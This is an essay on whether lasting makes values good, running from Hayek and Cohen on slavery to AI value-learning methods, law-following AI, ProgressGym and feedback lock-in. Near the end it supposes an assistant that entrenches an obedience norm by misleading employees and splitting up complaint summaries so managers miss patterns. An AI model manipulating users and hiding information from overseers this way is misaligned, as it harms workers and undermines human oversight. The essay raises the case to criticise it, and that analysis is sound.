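In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek argued that the billions of people now alive could not feed themselves without property, contracts and trade. He denied that the traditions left by group selection must be good, and remarked that cockroaches had survived for a long time too. His argument gives anyone who wants these people to live a reason to keep those rules, but it gives no reason to think a rule is good merely because it outlasted others. For most of recorded history, the rules of the most successful trading societies also allowed slavery.

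### Railton on neglected interests

Railton looked for the pressure inside a society. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would be hard for him to digest. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids, so Railton says that clear fluids are in his interest. If Lonnie happens to drink some and feels better, he will probably choose them next time. His wants will have moved closer to his interests, even though he still doesn't know what was wrong.

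Railton thinks societies can learn in a similar way. On his account, an arrangement is morally right if fully informed people who counted everyone's interests equally would approve of it. When a society discounts a group's interests, its members become dissatisfied. They may work badly, disobey or revolt, which gives other people a reason to take their interests into account. Railton expected an uneven trend towards including the interests of social groups that are, in words Cofnas quotes, "capable of some degree of mobilization".

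The pressure a group can exert depends on its strength as well as on how badly others treat it. A few hundred dockers can close a port by striking, while a few hundred domestic servants, each living in a different house, can do very little even if their employers are much crueller. Mobilisation is not always necessary, though. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell point out that many societies have become more concerned about animals, which cannot organise at all.

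### Cohen on the end of slavery

Joshua Cohen applied a related argument to slavery in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). It has four steps:

1. Slavery conflicted with the slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. It was unjust because slaves could not have reasonably agreed to it if they had been free and informed.
3. The conflict with their interests made slavery less viable.
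4. Calling slavery unjust helps to explain why it ended, and adds something to the observation that it conflicted with slaves' interests.

There is good historical evidence for step 3. Sparta held the people of Messenia as helots, or bound labourers, for about three centuries. The Spartans feared a revolt so much that they formally declared war on the helots every year. In the American Civil War, enslaved people fled to the Union lines in large numbers, and most of the roughly 180,000 Black soldiers in the Union army had been slaves. A slaveholding state at war runs the risk that its enemy will offer freedom to its enslaved workers.

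But discontent alone did not end slavery in either place. A Theban army freed Messenia in 369 BC. American slavery was profitable in 1860, and the price of slaves had risen during the 1850s. Without the Civil War, slavery might have lasted decades longer. Cohen can accept this, because he claims that injustice contributed to the end of slavery, not that it made the end inevitable.

Step 4 is harder to establish. Like slavery, imprisonment conflicts with people's interest in autonomy, yet prisoners' discontent has not ended it. According to Cohen, slavery was different partly because many people who were not slaves came to see the slaves' complaints as legitimate. In 1833 Parliament received petitions against colonial slavery with more than a million signatures, and it then paid slaveholders £20 million to free their slaves. Most of the petitioners had nothing material to gain. Cohen thinks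 they believed slavery was unjust partly because it was in fact unjust.

A sceptic will answer that the petitioners' belief explains what they did whether or not it was true. They had read about whippings and separated families, and the accounts would have moved them even if there were no moral facts. Cohen replies that the facts that moved them were the ones that made slavery unjust. That is plausible, but people who reject moral facts can accept the same history. The evidence supports the claim that slaves' interests and abolitionists' convictions helped to end slavery much better than it supports any particular account of what injustice is.

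Railton and Cohen both need an account of justice that does not mention how long institutions last. If "unjust" meant "unlikely to last", Cohen would be saying that slavery ended partly because it was unlikely to last, which explains nothing. Similarly, a doctor who thinks that smoking shortens lives cannot define smoking as whatever shortens lives. Anyone who relies on Cohen's explanation cannot also define goodness as persistence.

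If the South had won the war and kept slavery for another thousand years, the definition would imply that slavery was good. Railton and Cohen would say that it was still unjust and that something had blocked the pressure for change. Their theories support using persistence only as evidence of moral value, and only where people with complaints have had the time and freedom to act on them.

### Huemer and the worldwide trend

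In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer describes several centuries of reform as a move towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence. Countries with different religions and histories have abolished slavery, stopped using torture as a legal punishment, given women the vote and given up colonies. If moral beliefs changed at random, societies should have moved in different directions. Huemer thinks the best explanation of their convergence is that people have gradually recognised moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.

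Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truths. Most people have always disliked being bullied, so forager men banded together to prevent any one man from dominating them. Farming societies brought back powerful rulers, and their subjects resisted when they could. They took much longer to succeed because a king with an army is harder to overthrow than one strong man in a band of a few dozen. As societies became safer and richer, people grew less used to violence and more able to empathise with others. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks objective moral truth. When groups promote moral beliefs that serve their own interests, the group with the most social and political influence prevails. He thinks natural selection alone can explain why people empathise.

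Other explanations cover parts of the trend. Jeroen Hopster suggested in 2020 that trade and shared information lead societies to conform to a global culture, which now happens to be fairly liberal. Buchanan and Powell think people extend moral concern to outsiders who no longer seem threatening. Cofnas objects that this cannot explain why men began to treat women better, because men never oppressed women out of fear that they were a dangerous foreign group.

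Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither believers in objective moral truth nor their opponents. His explanation is a serious problem for Huemer, but less so for Railton. If moral facts are facts about everyone's interests, they change societies partly through people who resist abuse for selfish reasons. Self-interest is still an unreliable moral guide, because the foragers Cofnas describes treated the men of their own group as equals but were often permanently at war with their neighbours.

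If Huemer is right, liberalism was already true in 1500, when very few people accepted it, so its spread did not make it true. Karnofsky makes a similar point in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, without assuming that morality is objective. He cares how a later version of himself would judge his choices, provided that self has learned and reflected more, but he does not count a change as progress merely because it comes later.

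### How societies lose moral gains

Buchanan and Powell's theory in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) also explains why the trend can reverse. They think human moral psychology responds to conditions that resemble dangers our ancestors faced. When outsiders seem to bring disease, compete for scarce resources or threaten a group's way of life, people restrict moral concern to their own group. When life is prosperous and safe, they can extend it to outsiders. A perceived danger is enough to make people restrict their concern, so a politician can cause this by persuading them that outsiders are a threat.

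Jews gained equal civil rights throughout the German Empire in 1871. The Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935, and during the war German authorities in occupied Poland put up posters linking Jews with lice and typhus. In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896. The state then adopted new voting rules, and by 1904 about 1,300 were registered.

Such losses do not refute Huemer, since a trend can be uneven. But if Buchanan and Powell are right, the trend's direction depends on conditions that nobody can guarantee. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. If famine and epidemics continued for a thousand years, narrow, hostile moralities might last as long. A definition based on persistence would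 then count those moralities as good because hardship had sustained them.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson sees the rapid moral change of the last few centuries as a danger. He has argued since 2024 that modern cultures are drifting away from what is adaptive, meaning what helps them survive and spread. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People inherit most of their habits and values by copying others, especially those who seem successful.
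2. They can test a technique locally. For instance, they can judge a way of fishing by how many fish it catches.
3. They cannot test a shared value in this way. The test is whether whole communities that hold it grow or die out.
4. Such tests have become rare, because there are fewer separate cultures and less war and famine.
5. Values have meanwhile changed much faster, largely because activists within each culture have pushed for change.
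6. So nothing has checked whether most of the new values help a culture to last, and many probably do not.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 come from Hanson's *Fear Change* (2025), which allows that some unknown mechanism might make activists' victories match what is adaptive. His *Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds that modern people hold more abstract values, which are harder to copy accurately. A child can copy her parents' habit of bowing to the elderly almost exactly, but if they tell her to respect everyone, she has to guess what they mean from how they behave, and her brother may guess differently.

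Hanson's main evidence of harm is falling fertility. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, he says that birth rates are declining because people have broken the process that made humans so successful. He often contrasts the modern world with the Amish, who live in separate religious communities and double in number about every twenty years. North America has about 400,000 Amish, so fifteen more doublings would bring them to 13 billion in three centuries. Critics doubt that the Amish could keep growing for so long without changing. As their numbers grew, some might adopt liberal values and leave.

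Most of Hanson's argument does not require adaptive values to be good by definition, though it is easy to read him that way. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical post about a talk he gave in 2024, quotes him as calling a future dominated by the Amish and Mennonites "pretty bad", partly because it would be less liberal. Someone who thought survival made a culture good would have to welcome that future.

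The post asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection is working as usual if more fertile cultures replace liberal ones. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that they would lose if a very different one replaced it, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. This is advice for people who want their culture to last, and it does not imply that longer-lasting cultures are better.

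At times Hanson has gone further and defended reviving social Darwinism, in the sense of studying how best to take part in the struggle for existence and promote it. When critics raise Moore's open-question argument, he answers that it counts equally against every concrete claim about where moral value lies. That reply is fair, because Moore did aim the argument at every proposed definition. But it does not answer the objection from institutionalised wrongs such as slavery, which applies only to standards that approve of whatever lasts.

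Hanson's argument avoids the is-ought objection if it is read as advice, but adaptiveness helps people keep what they value only if they can survive without giving it up. Otherwise they face a hard choice between survival and their values. Suppose a liberal country found that it could raise its birth rate by barring women from universities. Its population might then last longer, but it would have lost the liberal culture that people wanted to save.

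A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked whether drift might be good, pointing out that most people in 1500 would have been horrified by a world where women vote and own land. Abolition is a useful test of this idea. Campaigners changed British attitudes to slavery within about fifty years, without waiting to see whether societies that rejected it would outlast those that kept it. Hanson writes in *Fear Change* that change can be good when people check that each change "makes us better". The campaigners checked by collecting testimony about what slavery did to people. That testimony could show that abolition would make things better, even if it did not show that Britain would last longer.

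Ideas may also survive without benefiting the people who hold them. *Cultural Evolution and its Discontents* compares cultural systems to parasites that have evolved to survive by exploiting people. Hanson does not want to leave everything to collapse and replacement. In a 2026 post, he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

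### Whether good values can compete

Hanson worries that modern values are uncompetitive because nobody has tested them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), asked whether good values might lose even if the people who hold them compete as well as they can. He had in mind the very distant future, after advanced AI, when agents with different values might compete for resources across the universe.

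Carlsmith distinguishes the problem of an arms race from the harder problem that good values might be a disadvantage in themselves. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer fewer weapons, so both gain if they can agree to stop. One reason to think good values are not a disadvantage in themselves is what AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. If an agent that wants only to make paperclips competes with one that wants people to be happy, the second can copy everything the first does to gain resources and differ only in how it finally uses them.

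This fails against what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something else cannot copy this strategy without destroying what it wanted. It cannot make a deal with the locusts either, because they want to burn the resources. In a less exotic case, a shipping company that refuses to use forced labour cannot adopt a rival's cheapest methods without abandoning its principle.

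Carlsmith points out that the evidence of liberal societies competing very well covers about a century, which is a small sample of the political arrangements people might try. He also expects human labour to become uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. If so, the pressure Railton described may weaken. Planters had to worry about discontented slaves partly because they needed them to cut tobacco, but rulers who did not need people's work would have less to fear from a strike.

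It is very uncertain how bad unrestrained competition would be. One commenter gave defenders about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith adds that locusts might be conscious and would have to be highly intelligent. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, despite the risk that the control becomes tyrannical. If the locusts won, their values would count as good under a persistence standard, even though only control of the galaxies would have changed.

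### The length of the run

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Someone who judged slavery in Guadeloupe by whether it had lasted would have condemned it in 1795, approved of it in 1803 and condemned it again in 1849. A defender of this standard could count only the final result, but would then have to approve of slavery if a tyrant restored it a year before an asteroid killed everyone.

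Treating survival as evidence avoids this problem, because evidence can build up gradually. Suppose that just institutions have a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year and unjust ones a 0.5% chance, and that someone begins with even odds that an institution is just:

| Years survived | Just institutions remaining | Unjust institutions remaining | Chance that a survivor is just |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 60% |
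| 500 | 61% | 8% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | 98% |

On these figures, survival is weak evidence that an institution is just after a century and strong evidence after a millennium. But the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that an institution ends when it collapses in one place. Slavery outlasted the western Roman Empire because the kingdoms that replaced it also kept slaves. An institution can outlast every society it damages if new societies keep adopting it.

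### Knowing the result in time

Even if every wrong is eventually condemned, people have to decide what to do before that happens. A woman born into slavery in Guadeloupe in 1775 would have been freed at 19, enslaved again at 27, and freed for good only if she lived to 73. Telling her in 1803 that the long-run outcome was not yet known would not have helped her or anyone deciding whether to hide her.

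The defender could try to predict what will last. An abolitionist in 1803 might have argued that slavery would eventually fail because slaves suffered under it, resisted it and would never freely accept it. But these facts already gave her strong reasons to condemn slavery, whether or not she knew it would fail. Those reasons would have been just as good if slavery had survived for another five hundred years.

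Some predictions do not rely on moral reasons. A general might predict that slavery would last because the slaveholders had more cannon. His prediction could be better than the abolitionist's, but she would learn from it only how difficult her task was.

### Those strong enough to entrench their values

A regime might kill everyone who opposes it and watch the rest so closely that nobody can organise. AI systems that monitored every conversation could make such surveillance cheaper. If lasting made values good, catching dissidents would improve the regime's values by helping it last. On Railton's account, the police would merely be stopping discontent from having its usual effect, so the regime's survival would be very little evidence of whether its subjects' interests counted.

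People can also entrench good values. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would remove the state's duty to protect human dignity. The drafters had just seen what a state without that duty could do, and they made the duty permanent because they already thought dignity mattered. The rule has lasted more than 75 years, but human dignity was just as worth protecting in 1940, when German law did not protect it.

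## Learning values from conduct, custom and law: AI systems to 2026

Developers cannot write down everything they want an AI system to aim at, so many rely on value learning, in which the system infers its aims from human behaviour, judgments or texts. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program takes records of what people do and works out which goal would make that behaviour sensible. Companies train chatbots partly by another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. In both methods, developers use facts about what people do or prefer to settle what the system ought to do.

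A vote in Pennsylvania shows the risk. In 1838 a convention rewriting the state's constitution decided, by 77 votes to 45, to let only white men vote. The exclusion became law after a narrow majority of the state's voters approved the constitution that autumn.

A reward model trained on the delegates' votes would learn to score the white-only clause about 0.54 higher than the alternative. In the usual method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's, and a split of 77 to 45 is a probability of 63%. Asking the same delegates again would only make the 0.54 more precise. If developers then trained a chatbot to get the highest score it could, it would recommend the clause nearly every time, not 63% of the time, and the 45 dissenters would have almost no effect on its advice.

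The votes also don't record why each delegate voted as he did. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) points out that a person who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding. The record looks the same in every case. More records would help predict the next choice but would not show which choices people ought to have made.

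### Mimetic and anchored alignment in 2018

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the is-ought gap to these methods. They call alignment mimetic when a system imitates what people do, prefer or say about values, and anchored when designers tie its behaviour to things worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except in familiar cases such as when a murderer asks where his intended victim is.

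An argument from what people do to what machines ought to do therefore lacks a premise, and the obvious one to add is "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this premise makes the argument valid, but they give two reasons to reject it. First, most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. Second, the premise would require machines to adopt some values that people observe in one another but do not want to have themselves.

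A designer could answer that "our values" means the values people endorse, not the ones their conduct reveals. This deals with petty cheating, since most people who cheat a little still think they should not, but not with the Pennsylvania vote, which Kim and colleagues use as an example of how badly voting can perform as a moral tool. The delegates debated the clause and endorsed it, so a machine that shared their considered values would have endorsed it too.

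Two of the paper's other examples show that what a system learns depends on whom it imitates. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people who wrote to it on Twitter. After users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began producing similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A robot wheelchair that learned from pedestrians picked up the useful habit of keeping to the right. This worked because its designers had already made a judgement about good conduct and chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to imitate. On a crowded New York pavement, it might have learned to jostle people instead.

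Kim and colleagues preferred a hybrid approach that judges actions by ethical principles but treats custom as a source of some of the relevant facts. Suppose a driver wants to push into moving traffic from a side street without waiting for a gap. Where other drivers expect this and make room, he can do it safely, and so can everyone else. Elsewhere it causes crashes. A system therefore has to learn the local custom to choose an action, but it does not have to treat the custom as correct.

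One of their principles is that an agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone they apply to acts on them. A man who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same. The white-only clause might pass, since delegates who excluded a minority because they had the votes could consistently expect the same plan to succeed wherever one group outnumbers another. But the clause violates a second principle, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed or implied consent.

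However, custom can distort the second principle. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who drive where pushing in is normal implicitly consent to it. Someone who dislikes the custom can take the bus, but a Black Pennsylvanian could avoid the new constitution only by leaving the state. A system that inferred consent from a custom's existence alone would conclude that he had agreed to his own exclusion.

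### Fitting in with the norms of each setting

Other researchers see no need for a common moral anchor. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would agree about values. They think conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together despite persistent deep disagreements. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?"

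On this approach, a good system behaves appropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may suit an assistant for comedy writers, but not one that answers a company's technical support line. The academic version of their essay proposes giving systems much more information about their surroundings and letting communities customise them. Systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval, and many overlapping bodies would share control.

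*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by several of the same researchers, defines a behaviour as normative when a widely conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it. Sanctions include frowns and gossip as well as prison. The definition does not require a norm to be fair. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues revised the theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which compares people to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue a text from a vast number of examples. They argue that people mostly act by completing a pattern that answers the question of what someone like them does in such a situation. They also hold that the content of norms is largely arbitrary.

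Abolitionists opened a large meeting hall in Philadelphia in May 1838. Within days a mob burned it down while the authorities did little to stop it. A system that learned what was appropriate from such sanctions would have learned that speaking up for Black citizens there was inappropriate.

Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They say that plural societies rely on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, although people constructed these standards too. They also want to spread power so widely that no single group can dominate. Spreading power would have given Black Philadelphians some protection, because their churches and schools could have used systems that reflected their own view of the clause. But only one rule could apply at the polling station. The proposal lets communities customise systems within broader social constraints, and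 the broadest constraint was a constitution whose voting clause included the word "white".

The approach is designed to prevent destructive conflict, and it is much more persuasive as advice on how a system should behave among people who disagree than as a way to judge what those people have settled on. Leibo and colleagues cite the United States government's enforcement of desegregation, after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, as an example of coercion keeping a disliked rule in place. Coercion had also kept segregation in place, so their account explains how either rule could last. A system that valued only stability would have no reason to prefer desegregation.

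### Recording the reasons behind values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask what makes one norm better than another. They criticise systems that store values as a bare ranking of options. Such a ranking can record that a society once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not why, so the change looks as arbitrary as a change in fashion. Storing values as plain text is not much better, because an instruction to be helpful does not settle whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

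They propose representing values together with what they are for and how they relate to one another. A new value would then have to improve on an old one. It might correct an error or omission in the old value, or resolve a conflict between two others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see that both matter because they show respect for the listener, and this helps her judge when each should give way.

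Their main illustration is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who tested it on a representative sample of 500 Americans. It works in four stages:

1. A chatbot asks participants how an AI system should handle a sensitive request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who began by wanting to quote the Bible ended by wanting to help the girl consult mentors with more experience of life.
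3. Participants look at pairs of values and say whether a person would become wiser by moving from one to the other in that situation.
4. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph" and look for the values that people tend to regard as the wisest.

Eighty-nine percent of participants thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, because people on opposite sides of a bitter dispute accepted a common procedure. But their acceptance does not show that the result was right.

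The method would have preserved much more of the dispute in Pennsylvania than the tally of 77 to 45 does. In 1838 Robert Purvis, a Black abolitionist in Philadelphia, wrote an appeal to the state's voters on behalf of the "forty thousand citizens" about to lose their rights. He gave several reasons, including that they paid taxes and had held the right to vote under the old constitution. A system that stored reasons could compare his with the delegates' and show what the delegates left out.

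But someone has to judge that they left out something important. Edelman and colleagues say that a change should be an improvement according to the person who holds the value, or the moral community. Many of the 77 delegates would have said that a person grew wiser by moving from Purvis's view to theirs. If the researchers had interviewed only people who could vote under the new constitution, the moral graph could have favoured the clause. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to insist on including Black Pennsylvanians, based on a principle of equality that the delegates rejected.

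### A floor under local values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to making AI systems reflect whatever values people happen to hold. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections was common. A system that helped users adapt to such practices would help perpetuate them.

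Kazeev and Phan want developers to set a floor that local preferences cannot override. The system should aim for competence, meaning advice that solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it should adapt freely to local preferences, for instance by giving different career advice to people who expect to support their parents. Kazeev and Phan choose these standards because developers can check them against something other than approval, such as whether a forecast turned out right or whether a treatment worked, even if the patient liked it.

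The floor handles corporal punishment fairly well. Hitting children at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a requirement to act lawfully does not rule it out there. But when a parent asks how to raise a healthy, well-behaved child, evidence that hitting harms children is directly relevant to that goal, and a competent system would report it even where most parents approve of hitting.

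The Pennsylvania clause is harder for Kazeev and Phan. The floor would prevent a system from repeating false claims about Black voters, but a delegate could still ask for competent, honest and lawful help in drafting the clause without any false statements. Kazeev and Phan count a dispute as legitimate, meaning that systems may adapt to local values, if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and both sides respect the floor. By that test, the 1838 dispute over whether Black men should vote was legitimate.

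Kazeev and Phan add that supporting the rule of law does not mean obeying every statute blindly, and that systems may still refuse lawful requests that would do harm. But they define the rule of law by how predictably and impersonally officials apply rules, whatever those rules contain. As Hart observed, officials can apply a hideous law with perfect impartiality. Kazeev and Phan's most detailed advice on bad statutes concerns laws that require systems to lie or leave things out, and the white-only clause required neither. Condemning the clause would require a further standard, such as equal political rights, which their floor does not include.

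### Law as a source of values and as a limit

Some lawyers give legislation a larger role. John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) proposed that AI systems learn human values largely from law. The proposal is strong in some respects, because legislatures and courts have turned vague aims into detailed rules, tested them on hard cases and given the losing side a hearing. In a democracy, their decisions have a legitimacy that a company's paid raters lack. But Pennsylvania law in 1839 was also authoritative, detailed and publicly approved, and a system that learned from it would have learned that political rights belong to white men.

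In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) ask only that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, refuse to break important laws even when their owners tell them to. They worry that an official or criminal could otherwise command perfectly obedient henchmen. A law-following agent could still refuse a lawful but wicked order, such as one to help draft the white-only clause.

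The federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 set a $500 penalty for harbouring a runaway, so an agent that always obeyed the law could not have sheltered one. A supporter of O'Keefe's proposal can accept this drawback in order to prevent agents from committing crimes whenever they, or their owners, think the law is wrong. The proposal is a rule about conduct, and it does not imply that the runaway ought to have been returned.

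### Why updating does not settle the direction

Any of these systems will go out of date if its developers set its values once and never revise them, which Spizzirri calls closure. He argues that facts about behaviour cannot determine what is right, that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, and that the spread of AI changes what older instructions mean. For example, a system told to obtain consent may satisfy the instruction's wording by building so much trust that users approve whatever it suggests. The usual remedy for each of these problems runs into another. Collecting more data does not help if the data reflect conflicting values, and tracking several values separately does not help if their meanings keep changing.

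Spizzirri thinks frequent retraining is only a partial answer, because the system works towards a fixed target between updates. He distinguishes four things that can become closed to revision: the system's internal settings, the goal it optimises, human oversight, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. An open system could revise its goal and concepts through continuing contact with people who argue about morality and with the consequences of its actions. He concedes that nobody knows whether such a system is possible, and that its values might drift or people might manipulate it.

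Openness would have helped a system stop endorsing the clause's exclusion of Black men once the law changed. A system whose values were fixed in 1839 would still have approved of the exclusion in 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment to the federal constitution forbade it. But a system started in 1790, when Pennsylvania's constitution gave the vote to tax-paying freemen without mentioning race, might have learned to exclude Black men by 1838 if developers had kept updating it from public debate. Continuous updating lets a system adopt a society's new wrongs as easily as its corrections. Moral argument is also something people do, so a system that learns from it needs some way to tell a better argument from a more popular one.

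### Training models on past centuries

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2024) used history to study this problem in *ProgressGym*. They collected text from nine centuries, the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and produced 18 language models that imitate writers of those periods. The models stand in for people whose values change, and other researchers can use them to test value-learning methods on three tasks:

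- following values as they change from one century to the next
- predicting the next change before it happens
- managing the feedback that arises when people influence a system and the system influences them

One of their baseline methods keeps learning from the latest period, while another projects past changes forward. The second could anticipate a reform that is not yet popular. But a test that rewards a method for matching the next century's opinions treats those opinions as correct, so Karnofsky's warning about confusing progress with the passage of time applies. Projecting a trend is no safer in itself, since in Pennsylvania between 1790 and 1838 the trend in voting rights for Black men was towards exclusion.

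The historical models are also imperfect stand-ins. Qiu and colleagues made them by further training modern models, which had already been trained on a great deal of recent writing. In late 2025 a Zurich group described Ranke-4B, a set of models it was training from scratch on texts written before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. This method removes most of the leakage from later periods, but not the bias in who got to publish. A collection of texts from 1838 will contain far more writing by slaveholders and their newspapers than by slaves, most of whom the law or their owners prevented from learning to write.

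### Feedback between people and models

A value learner can also change the opinions it learns from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then train on what those users write. The paper predicts that this will reduce the variety of opinion and may eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. In the worst case, one set of values becomes very hard to change, a state called lock-in.

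A simple calculation shows how the loop could work. Suppose 55% of people think a custom is harmless. A chatbot reports the majority view, and after each round of training one in ten of the remaining dissenters adopts it:

| Rounds of training | Share who think the custom harmless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 95% |

Nobody learns anything about the custom during those 20 rounds. If the figure had started at 45%, the same process would have produced a near-consensus that the custom was harmful. The final figure merely magnifies a small initial difference, but an observer who saw only that figure might mistake it for the considered judgement of almost everyone.

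The researchers looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages and found sudden, lasting drops after OpenAI released new versions of the underlying GPT models. They describe this as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

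The study gives some reason to think that models affect what people write, but much less reason to think that they have locked in any moral view. A new version of a model may attract different users or lead the same users to bring different tasks, and either could reduce the variety of people's messages without changing anyone's beliefs. In some cases variety increased over time, which the researchers think may be because people found more uses for the models. A drop in variety also doesn't mean that error has increased, since messages would become less varied if everyone stopped believing a falsehood.

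### Conventions among language models

Norms can also form among AI systems without humans taking part. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli adapted a game in which Centola and colleagues had paid pairs of people for choosing the same name. In groups of 24 to 200, pairs of language-model agents chose from a short list of names, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its own recent encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

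The groups still settled on shared names. They also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents had shown no preference before interacting. The bias came from the interactions, so a developer checking each agent separately would have missed it. Small sets of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established one, though the number of agents needed depended heavily on the model and the name.

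A letter used as a name has no moral importance, and these agents could gain or lose only points. The experiment matters here because a growing share of text and online activity comes from language models. A system that infers norms from what most participants do may pick up a convention that no person considered, along with the ones people chose.

### A system that shapes its own standard

These risks become much worse if developers adopt persistence as the definition of value. Suppose a company sells an assistant to most employers in a country. It drafts staff rules, answers employees' questions and summarises their complaints for managers. The company instructs it to promote good norms, and defines a good norm as one that endures. The assistant has to choose between two norms, and it estimates how likely each is to survive for 50 years:

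| Norm | If the assistant does nothing | If the assistant promotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may question instructions | 60% | 70% |
| Staff must obey without comment | 40% | 95% |

Promoting free questioning helps only a little, because people who are free to question everything sometimes question that norm too. Promoting silent obedience works better. The assistant can draft contracts that punish comment, tell each worried employee that everyone else accepts the rule, and summarise complaints one at a time so that no manager notices a pattern and workers who object never find one another. An assistant that maximises endurance therefore chooses obedience, and if the norm is still in force 50 years later, the company's definition implies that it chose correctly.

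All of this could happen without a software fault or a malicious owner. The obedience norm prevails because it suppresses the criticism that might have ended it. Powerful regimes have long protected their values in this way, but a regime can usually tell the difference between keeping its values in force and showing that they are good. The definition leaves the assistant unable to make this distinction, because it equates the two.

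The company could try counting only what would have happened without the assistant. On the figures above, free questioning would then win by 60% to 40%. But the assistant would still approve of any wrong that lasts without its help, as slavery did for thousands of years. The estimate would also become guesswork once nearly every employer used the assistant, since few workplaces would remain to show what happens without it.

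Leibo and colleagues consider what might happen when AI systems become able to manipulate the feedback they learn from. In the academic version of their essay, they recommend building robust, decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them. This is sensible advice and would make the assistant's strategy harder to carry out. But calling the strategy manipulation implies that the employees' complaints were worth hearing for some reason besides their effect on how long the rule lasts. If endurance were all that mattered, hiding the complaints would be an effective way to do good.

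A system that treated lasting only as evidence would have no incentive to entrench rules. As Mill argued about male authority, a rule's survival is no evidence for it if the rule would have lasted whether or not it was just. The system would therefore learn nothing about whether a rule was just by entrenching it. A developer who wants to use the history of customs should give it to the system as evidence about something else, such as how people's lives went, and exclude any persistence that the system itself helped to produce.

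### Deferring in action while keeping the standard open

A more cautious design would separate how a system acts from how it evaluates norms. The system would normally follow the law and local norms, prefer steps that people can reverse, and tell users when it declines to help. It would judge those norms by a separate standard, which developers would not train to agree with whatever the system is currently allowed to do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, moves in this direction. It allows a model to reach unusual conclusions in ethical inquiry but sets a very strong default of conventional behaviour.

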